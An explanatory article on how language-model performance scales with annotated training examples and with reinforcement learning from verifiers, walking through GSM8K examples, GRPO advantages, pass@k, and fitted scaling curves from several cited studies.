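# How AI performance scales with annotated data and with reinforcement learning from verifiers

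## What are annotated data, verifiers and scaling laws?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that the model's behaviour depends on. Most training uses ordinary text that people wrote for other reasons. Developers then add two more kinds of training. In the first, the model imitates examples that people have annotated with a label, a worked solution, a preference between two answers, or an answer key. In the second, called reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model attempts tasks on its own, and a program or a second model (the verifier) judges whether each answer is correct. Training then pushes the model towards the answers that passed.

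Training on annotated data and reinforcement learning from verifiers both improve models, but each further gain usually takes a multiple of the data or compute that the last one took. Researchers describe this relation with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to training runs of different sizes. How fast AI systems can keep improving depends a good deal on how steep the curves they describe are and where they flatten.

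### One problem through three stages of training

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems. People wrote all the problems and their solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. How many does each person get? Four times two dozen is 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. The team checked whether different workers arrived at the same answers, and estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

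Pretraining comes first. The model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next. People still write the text, mostly for other purposes, and collect and clean it. The model's error at each token is called the loss, and it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Suppose a web page contains Beth's problem with its solution. If the model gives the final "6" a probability of 50%, the loss at that token is 0.69, and if it gives 90%, the loss is 0.11. Pretraining on suitable text can make a model much better at school problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the company DeepSeek, describes a small model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved 2.9% of GSM8K at the start and 20.5% after training on a further 150 billion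 tokens of mathematical text.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but trains the model on different text, in this case Beth's question followed by a solution that a person wrote. Each token of that solution becomes more probable as a continuation of the question. This stage requires the most work from annotators because someone has to write out the steps, but the steps improve accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% when the training solutions included the steps.

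In reinforcement learning with a verifier, people supply the question, the answer key and a short checking program, but no written solution. The model receives the question and writes its own reasoning and an answer. The program then extracts the last number and compares it with the correct answer, 6. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of language models, gave this method the name most papers now use, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model received 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise, minus a penalty if it drifted far from its starting behaviour. The team trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, some with mathematics problems and some with instructions that a program can check the model followed. On GSM8K, the version with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6%. The version with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little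 left to gain on that test.

Such a checker tests only the final number. An attempt that adds the 4 and the 2 in Beth's question also ends in 6, so the program accepts it. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Their own verifiers were language models trained on attempts marked right or wrong using the answer key. They used these verifiers after training to choose the best of 100 attempts at each problem, which helped about as much as using a model 30 times larger.

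Developers sometimes depart from this order. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek alternated the two methods when training the full R1 model.

### One step of group-based reinforcement learning

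A reinforcement learning algorithm uses verdicts of "right" or "wrong" to update the model. According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the usual algorithm, at least in published work on reasoning models, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question with one another.

Say the model makes four attempts at Beth's problem. The first works through 96 cookies and answers 6. The second forgets about the dozens, shares 8 cookies among 16 people and answers one half. The third takes a dozen to be ten and answers 5, and the fourth stops at 96. The verifier gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group average is 0.25, and subtracting it from each score yields what the literature calls the advantage:

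advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the group

The correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's number. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the other three less probable. Beyond a set limit, shifting these probabilities further in the same update no longer improves the training objective. The scores don't identify which lines of the reasoning were good, but each update makes the model somewhat more likely to write the kind of solution that worked, and these small changes accumulate over many questions and steps.

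The original recipe also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. This division seems to matter little, since Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found similar performance with and without it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. *DeepSeekMath* also scored its attempts with a trained reward model, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the version that uses ones and zeros from an answer check.

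The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by using the group average, which requires several attempts at each question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question, and Khatri and colleagues drew 16.

If all four attempts at Beth's problem fail, or all four succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Wolfe points out that groups with only correct answers become more common as training goes on, so a growing share of the computation goes to problems that no longer help, unless the developers filter them out.

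### pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers report results as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. On Beth's problem, the model succeeded in one of four attempts, so its estimated pass@1 is 25% and its pass@4 is 100%. If all four attempts at a second problem failed, the estimated pass@1 over both problems would be 12.5% and pass@4 would be 50%.

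For values of k in between, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula in general use. Draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random selection of k attempts would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k from all n)

The benchmark's score is the average of this value over its problems. For Beth's problem and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only wrong attempts, so pass@2 is one half. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)² gives 44%, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased. They drew 200 attempts per problem to reduce the variance of the estimates.

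The two measures can differ greatly. Codex, the programming model in their paper, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. A high pass@k means that the model can produce correct answers within k samples, but this is of limited use to someone who needs one answer and can't check which samples are correct. With a further fine-tuned version of Codex, at least one of 100 programs passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, but choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

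### Three shapes of curve

A scaling law gives performance as a function of some input, such as the number of parameters, the number of annotated examples or the amount of computation. Researchers fit it to small training runs and use it to predict the results of larger ones. Most of the laws they have found take one of three shapes. In the table, x is the input, the other letters are fitted constants, and the scores in the last column are invented to illustrate the shapes.

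| Curve | Formula | Effect of a tenfold increase in x | Problems solved (%) at x = 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear growth | score = a + b × log₁₀(x) | adds b points | 30; 40; 50; 60 |
| Power law | error = a × x^(−b) | multiplies the remaining error by 10^(−b) | 20; 60; 80; 90 |
| Saturating curve | score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / x)^B) | small at first, largest around C_mid, then close to nothing | 24; 40; 56; 60 |

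With log-linear growth, each gain of ten points takes ten times as much additional input as the one before. In the table, the first ten points take 900 additional units, the next ten take 9,000 and the ten after that take 90,000. If this trend continued, it would eventually pass 100%, so it can only describe part of a longer curve. A power law avoids this problem because the error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the example, the exponent b is about 0.3, so each tenfold increase in input halves the error (80%, 40%, 20%, 10%). Researchers often add a constant to the formula to represent error that no amount of input removes.

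The saturating curve uses Khatri and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, where x is the computation spent. R₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches but never passes. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the example, R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 1,000 and B = 1.

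Papers nearly always draw these curves on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 100 to 1,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. On such an axis log-linear growth is a straight line. It looks like steady progress, and in a sense it is, but each step to the right costs ten times the previous one. On an ordinary axis the same numbers rise steeply and then seem to go nearly flat. (A power law needs logarithms on both axes to come out straight.)

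Data over a short range are often not enough to distinguish log-linear growth from the middle of a saturating curve. In the table, the saturating curve goes from 24 to 40 to 56, a gain of 16 points each time. Somebody who stopped at x = 10,000 would see three points on a straight line and might well expect 72 at the next step, but the curve gives 60.

Extrapolation can also go wrong when the training method changes, because a curve fitted to one method may not hold for a better one. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues assumed a log-linear trend in model size and estimated, "naively" by their own account, that fine-tuning would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. A little over two years later, the 7-billion-parameter model of *DeepSeekMath* reached 88.2% with about a millionth as many parameters. *DeepSeekMath* used far more mathematical text, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

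### From pretraining loss to problems solved

Scaling laws for language models started with pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation, with the trend for computation holding over eight orders of magnitude. The exponents are small (0.076, 0.095 and 0.050, respectively), so doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%. They advised developers to use extra computation mostly to train larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for runs of every length.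 Their formula, loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has one term that shrinks with the number of parameters N, one that shrinks with the number of training tokens D, and a floor E for the unpredictability of text itself. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

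These laws describe the loss, but most people care about whether a model solves problems. The loss is an average over every token in a test text, so a slightly better guess at any token lowers it, whereas a problem counts as solved only if the whole attempt is right. Beth's problem takes three calculations. A model that gets each one right half the time, independently, solves the problem 12.5% of the time, and a model that gets each right 90% of the time solves it 73% of the time. The share of problems solved also has to stay between 0 and 100%, so its curve must bend at both ends. Chen and colleagues found that as the models in one family of programming models grew, their loss followed a power law and their pass rates followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis.

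A recent example is Delphi, a series of models that share one recipe and differ in how much computation went into pretraining. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's forecasts of the final loss for its seven largest runs missed by 0.018 on average. The series' GSM8K scores were harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that they stayed near zero up to 10^22 operations and reached 25.9% at 10^23. An ordinary curve fitted to the scores of all the smaller models gave a prediction for the largest model that was 12 points too low. The team got a much closer prediction by making the test easier for the small models. A stronger model that could see the solution influenced their choice of tokens to a varying degree, which raised their scores above zero and produced a trend that could be extrapolated. From models trained with at most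 10^20 operations, this method predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points.

Others first predict the loss from model size and data, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) adopts this procedure from the developers of Meta's Llama 3. However, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that when the pretraining data stay the same, the loss does correspond to what a model can do, even across changes of size and architecture.

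In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the measure of performance is a pass rate from the outset. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit the saturating curve to the pass rate, in line with earlier work on bounded scores, and report that this fit was much more stable than a power-law fit.

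## How much does performance improve as annotated examples are added?

Researchers usually measure the effect of annotated data by training the same kind of model on increasingly large random subsets of one annotated dataset and scoring each version on the same test. This produces a learning curve, and most published curves show log-linear growth or follow a power law. The size of the gain depends on the task and, to a large extent, on what the model could do before this training.

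### Early curves for images, speech and translation

In 2017, image researchers still relied on ImageNet, a set of about a million labeled images that was more than five years old. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used a Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labeled them from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained an image model on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images, then fine-tuned each version to find objects in pictures. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of images, the log-linear growth described above. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, a 2021 survey, lists a later experiment with Instagram images that found the same pattern.

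The gains were small for the amount of data. A detector first trained on ImageNet scored 34.3 out of 100 on a standard test, and one first trained on the 300 million images scored 36.7, so roughly 250 times as many images (with noisier labels) added 2.4 points. Sun and colleagues thought this underestimated the value of the data, because they had reused training settings from work with a million images. The 300 million images also helped larger models more, adding about 3 points for a network with 152 layers and 1.9 for one with 50.

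Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, covered more tasks. They cut each training set into random parts, each about twice as large as the last, until the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. For each part they searched for the model size that fitted best. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time. The error followed a power law on every task, though with very different exponents:

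| Task | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in data | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| German-English translation | 0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% | 39,000 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents and assume that the power law continues to hold. Next-word prediction needs no annotators and is included for comparison. Theoretical work had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data, respectively. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller. Better model designs reduced the error at every dataset size but barely changed the exponent. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) later used such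 curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy. Language needed the most because its exponents were the smallest.

A power law describes only the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images for each of 1,000 categories, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected error to stop falling once there was enough data, partly because some labels are wrong, but none of their real tasks had reached that point. A curve may also flatten earlier because the model is too small. Their speech model with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of transcribed audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer.

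Hestness and colleagues found it curious that the image experiments had produced a logarithmic curve where theirs produced power laws. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. If the error starts at 70% and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.03, the first tenfold increase in data removes 4.7 points and the next removes 4.4, a difference too small to detect from four measurements between 10 and 300 million images. The choice of curve matters a good deal for extrapolation, though. Extrapolation is also difficult because, according to *How much data do you need?* (2024), the exponent that best fits the measured part of a curve can be quite different from the one that best predicts the rest.

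### Worked solutions for school mathematics

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on GSM8K, the dataset that includes the problem about Beth's cookies, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned several of Meta's LLaMA models on all 7,473 training problems with their human-written solutions, then on a half, a quarter and so on down to one thirty-second of the set (about 230 problems). Each doubling added about the same number of points, most steadily from one eighth of the set (about 930 problems) upwards. That range covers only an eightfold increase in data, and the team did not fit an equation to the results.

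Stronger models gained less from each doubling of the annotated data. Comparing the models' scores before and after fine-tuning on the full set also supports this. The "before" scores come from prompting the models with a few worked examples (usually eight), without further training.

| Model | Prompted (%) | Fine-tuned on human solutions (%) | Gain (points) | Fine-tuned with sampled solutions added (%) |
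|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14.6 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.8 | 43.0 | 25.2 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 28.7 | 50.0 | 21.3 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 35.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.9 | 59.3 | 8.4 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 56.8 | 63.2 | 6.4 | – |

Training on the same 7,473 solutions raised the smallest model's score by about 25 points and the largest model's by about 6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the better models had already learned much of the skill in pretraining, so they had less to learn from the solutions.

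The last column is for rejection sampling, which expands the set of solutions without anyone having to write more. A fine-tuned model makes many attempts at each training problem, a program discards those with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, and the rest are added to the human solutions. The developers then fine-tune the original pretrained model on the combined set. Unlike in reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model just imitates the attempts that passed.

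Most of those attempts are near-copies. LLaMA 7B got about 53 of 100 attempts at a typical problem right, but those 53 contained only about 5 distinct lists of equations. In Beth's problem, for example, one can count in dozens first or multiply 24 cookies per batch by four. Yuan and colleagues kept one correct attempt for each distinct list. Training on all the correct attempts worked about equally well but took much longer.

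Raising the number of attempts per problem from 3 to 100 increased the average number of distinct solutions only from 1.4 to 5.3. Pooling the attempts of four models gave almost 13 distinct solutions per problem, and training on them raised LLaMA 7B's score to 49.3%, more than 13 points above its score with the human solutions alone. Adding attempts from a fifth, larger model, LLaMA 33B, made no difference. LLaMA 33B had more or less memorized the training solutions, so it kept producing the same ones, and training it on its own attempts didn't help it either (54.5%, compared with 54.6% before). The pooled solutions of the four smaller models did not improve LLaMA 65B. Rejection sampling therefore helped the weaker models most, just as the human solutions had.

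Sampling 100 attempts per problem also took little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for the smallest model compared with 82,000 for its pretraining. But new solutions to existing problems help less than new problems do, and Yuan and colleagues point out that an educated person can solve hundreds of such problems in a day, while inventing varied ones is hard. A similar limit may explain why, in *SFT-TA* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the benefit of fine-tuning a model to find themes in interviews peaked at around 300 examples, which consisted of thirty paraphrases of each of ten themes.

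### A formula for model size and examples together

Far more annotated examples exist for translation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on two languages each and fine-tuned them on up to 25 million English-Chinese sentence pairs, 4.5 million English-German pairs or 900,000 news articles with summaries. The result they tracked was perplexity, which is calculated from the loss on the reference text. It followed

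loss = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, X is another input such as the number of parameters, and E is the part that neither of them can remove. The other letters are constants that differ from task to task. On English-German translation with model size as X, the formula missed the results held back for testing by 0.0048 on average, compared with 0.0079 for an additive formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the amount of pretraining data as X, the two did equally well. Some of the predictions for the largest English-Chinese model were well off, which Zhang and colleagues put down to having only four smaller sizes to fit and to unstable pretraining of that model.

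The formula fits what happened on GSM8K because it multiplies the two inputs. A tenfold increase in examples removes the same fraction of the reducible loss (everything above E) at every model size, but a larger model starts with less reducible loss. If that fraction is one fifth, the same law gives an improvement of 0.2 for a small model whose reducible loss is 1.0, and 0.1 for a larger model whose reducible loss is 0.5.

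The exponent also depends on the fine-tuning method. Adjusting every parameter of the model made better use of large datasets than freezing the model and training a small addition to it. With only a few thousand examples, training only a kind of artificial prompt tended to work better than training a slightly larger addition. The number of examples at which one method overtakes another varied so much between tasks that Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend any method in general.

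### When a few hundred labels are enough

A legal search task shows how much the starting model can matter. Lawyers search past judgments for sentences that explain what a legal term means, such as whether "vehicles" in the rule "No vehicles in the park" includes bicycles, and want to skip the many sentences that merely repeat the rule. *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues, 2025) used 42 legal concepts and more than 27,000 sentences. Two law students had rated each sentence on a four-step scale from no value to high value. The researchers fine-tuned one model with 184 million parameters and another with 435 million, then had them rank sentences about concepts that were not in the training data.

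The score below adds up the ratings of the ten sentences that the model ranks highest, with more weight on those near the top. It then divides this sum by the sum for a perfect ranking, so the maximum is 1. The left column shows the largest number of sentences that the team used for any one concept. The totals across all concepts are many times larger.

| Labeled sentences per concept | Small model, random choice | Small model, best-ranked first | Larger model, random choice | Larger model, best-ranked first |
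|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 200 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.754 |
| 500 | 0.496 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.704 |
| 1,000 | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| all | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.790 | 0.790 |

In the two columns for random choice, going from 100 to 1,000 sentences per concept raised the small model's score by 0.126 and the larger model's by 0.046. Labeling all the remaining sentences added another 0.133 for the small model and 0.011 for the larger one. The larger model scored higher with 100 sentences per concept than the small model did with all of them. A team that could afford only the larger model or thousands of extra labels would have done better here with the larger model.

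I would not read much into the exact point where the larger model levels off, or plan a budget around it. The model's score fell from 0.773 with 500 sentences to 0.744 with 600 and 0.742 with 700, and it varied widely between repeated runs. The gain from 0.773 to 0.790 with all the sentences is smaller than these fluctuations.

Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues gave the students' annotation guidelines and four rated examples to Qwen 2.5, an openly available general language model with 72 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, it scored 0.777, about the same as the larger classifier trained on 1,000 sentences per concept. When scored on the top hundred sentences instead of the top ten, Qwen reached 0.853, and no fine-tuned model scored above 0.791. People still had to write the guidelines, and the team recommends hand-labeling a small set, probably tens of sentences per concept, to check the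 model's ratings.

Medical reports give similar results. In *On the diminishing return of labeling clinical reports*, Lamare, Olatunji and Yao (2020) had experts label about 30,000 chest X-ray reports for ten kinds of abnormality and trained four types of classifier on parts of the set. Training on about 6,000 reports came close to training on all 30,000, with scores of 0.902 to 0.940 on the main test, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.941 to 0.950 for the full set. The gain from the extra reports was larger on a test using reports from a second source, where the weakest classifier rose from 0.852 to 0.927.

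BioBERT, the only one of the four classifiers with pretraining, had already trained on a large body of medical text and reached 0.920 with about 600 reports. One of the others scored 0.653 with the same 600 and needed ten times as many to reach 0.902. Lamare and colleagues attribute the early flattening in performance to radiologists' language, which varies much less than ordinary writing. Even a large dataset can have few examples of some categories. Only 1,057 of the 30,000 reports mention a collapsed lung, so a random 5% of the set contains about 50 of them, and at that size the classifiers did poorly on this and several other categories.

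### Does the choice of examples matter more than the number?

The "best-ranked first" columns in the table of legal results show what happened when Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues trained on the sentences an earlier model had ranked as most useful, instead of on random ones. The small model gained a lot, doing as well with 1,000 chosen sentences per concept as with the full set. For the larger model, the choice made no consistent difference, and at 500 sentences it did worse than with random ones. Because the earlier model had learned from thousands of labeled sentences about other concepts, the researchers treat the result as the best that careful selection could achieve.

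*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of such selection, known as data pruning. When examples are plentiful, it is better to keep the hard ones, because the easy ones mostly repeat what the model has already learned. When examples are scarce, it is better to keep the easy ones. With a good enough measure of difficulty, error can in theory fall faster than a power law as the pruned set grows, and experiments on image datasets showed signs of this. However, the large pool of examples must still be collected before it can be pruned.

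Small curated sets have also worked well for language models. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully selected prompts and responses. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The paper concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering.

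Two projects extended the idea to reasoning in 2025. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 817 mathematics problems with long, detailed solutions and reported 57.1% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Earlier fine-tuning on about a hundred times as many examples had reached 6.5%. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 problems out of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. The model trained on them solved 50.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 36.7% for a model trained on 1,000 problems drawn at random and 53.3% for one trained on all 59,000. That AIME set has only 30 problems, so the model trained on the selection solved four more problems than the random-draw model and one fewer than the full-pool model.

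In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that much larger sets still help. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to assemble reasoning examples, then used the best recipe to build a set of 1.2 million. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on this set solved 53% of the 2025 AIME problems, about 15 percentage points more than a same-sized model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. Part of the set's growth came from sampling up to 16 answers to each question from a stronger model, a method related to rejection sampling.

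These results can be reconciled because a scaling curve compares different amounts of the same kind of data, whereas the small sets used a different kind. The 817 examples in *LIMO* contained long chains of reasoning, while the larger set it outperformed consisted mostly of short solutions, so the comparison gives little indication of how well 8,000 or 80,000 examples of the better kind would work. Careful selection improves the results from a given number of examples, and adding more of equal quality can still help. The starting models also matter, since both reasoning projects used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, and strong models get most of their gain from the first few examples. Zhang and colleagues cite *LIMA* as evidence that a little data can give decent results, and report that more data still improved translation and summarization.

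The number of examples also leaves out much of the work needed to produce them. The 1,000 problems in *s1* were selected from a pool 59 times larger, and a stronger model wrote their solutions. A developer without such a pool or model would need another source of problems or solutions.

### Narrow classifiers and general models

For a classifier with one fixed task, a few hundred to a few thousand labels per category often provide most of the available gain, if the model has had suitable pretraining and no important category is rare. A team can check this before buying more labels by training once on a quarter of its labels and once on half. If the second run is barely better than the first, a bigger pretrained model or a general model with good instructions is probably a better investment than more labels.

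General language models have no such stopping point because they have no fixed list of tasks. Six thousand labeled X-ray reports may be close to enough for ten chest abnormalities, but they do little for contract law or competition mathematics. A thousand good examples can teach a strong model to answer questions in a helpful style. For hard reasoning, the *OpenThoughts* scores were still rising at over a million examples, at least for a small model. On the math benchmark GSM8K, Yuan and colleagues found that a lower pretraining loss improved every model they tested. They considered better pretraining more important than either human-written or model-generated solutions, although it took thousands of times as much computation.

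## What curve does reinforcement learning with a verifier follow?

Researchers mostly plot the performance of reinforcement learning with a verifier against compute. The number of examples, the natural measure for supervised fine-tuning, is less useful here because the model produces its own attempts and can return to the same problems many times. In controlled experiments on mathematics, each doubling of RL compute at first raises the pass rate by a similar amount. The longest runs then level off well below 100%, at a ceiling that depends on the model and the training method.

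### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning using a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they had randomly held out 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the average share of correct attempts gave one point on the curve.

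To these points they fitted the saturating curve described earlier:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute in GPU-hours and R(C) is the pass rate on the held-out problems. As before, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B is the steepness. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10% when B = 1, and 9 times as much when B = 2.

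Suppose a hypothetical training run has R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. At 5,000 GPU-hours the model solves 45% of the problems, halfway between 30% and 60%. The next four doublings of compute add about 5, 4, 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The first doubling takes 5,000 more GPU-hours and the fourth takes 40,000 more, which is eight times as much compute for less than a third of the gain.

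For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000 to check it. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the later points fell close to the extended curve. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and training to 45,000. The later points again fell close to the curve.

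These tests are less demanding than they might seem. With the constants fitted to the longest run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore confirmed that the curve had flattened, but it doesn't show whether someone could have predicted the ceiling from, say, the first 10,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made less than half of the gain.

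The choice of formula made a large difference. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law with its own ceiling, the form researchers usually fit to pretraining. Fitted to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, its ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the saturating curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are almost identical far beyond C_mid, so the power law gives the right ceiling if it is fitted only to the late part of a run, when most of the money has already been spent.

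The ceiling of 0.645 applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Scout, a larger model, had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. More compute in these runs also meant more passes over the same problems, so the curve can't show how much new problems would have improved performance.

### Which design choices raise the ceiling?

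Khatri and colleagues used most of the 400,000 GPU-hours to compare versions of the training method, so that they could separate the choices that raise A from those that only make the model approach it faster.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. In a typical run, 64 GPUs generated attempts and another 16 updated the model. The two groups ran different software, which computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, so small mismatches distort the update. Computing the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers in both groups raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

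CISPO, a different rule for limiting updates, had a much higher ceiling than the baseline method. The baseline, like standard GRPO, stops learning from a token in an update once the token's probability has moved past a set limit, while CISPO caps the weight of such tokens but keeps learning from them. Skipping problems on which all 16 attempts got the same score also helped, as did permanently dropping any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time.

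Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, had little effect on the ceiling. A system that sends each new version of the model to the generating GPUs immediately, even halfway through an attempt, trained much faster than one that alternates between generating and updating. Khatri and colleagues list both this choice and dropping easy problems among the details that mainly affect speed, but elsewhere they credit both with raising the ceiling.

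They then combined the best options into one recipe, ScaleRL, and removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time nearly every change affected only the speed. All the versions reached ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, roughly the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout. Going back to the baseline's update rule left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so going from 10% to 90% of the total gain requires multiplying compute by 12 instead of 9.

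Higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by repairing a weakness of the baseline method that the other parts of ScaleRL also compensate for, so it would not necessarily add nine points in general. The baseline was also unstable. After about 3,500 GPU-hours, the system was cutting off more than 10% of its attempts for being too long, and training deteriorated. The baseline's ceiling of 0.52 is an extrapolation from a short run rather than an observed plateau.

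With the full recipe in place, larger settings could still raise the ceiling:

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Smaller batch (512 instead of 768) | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Larger batch (2,048) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

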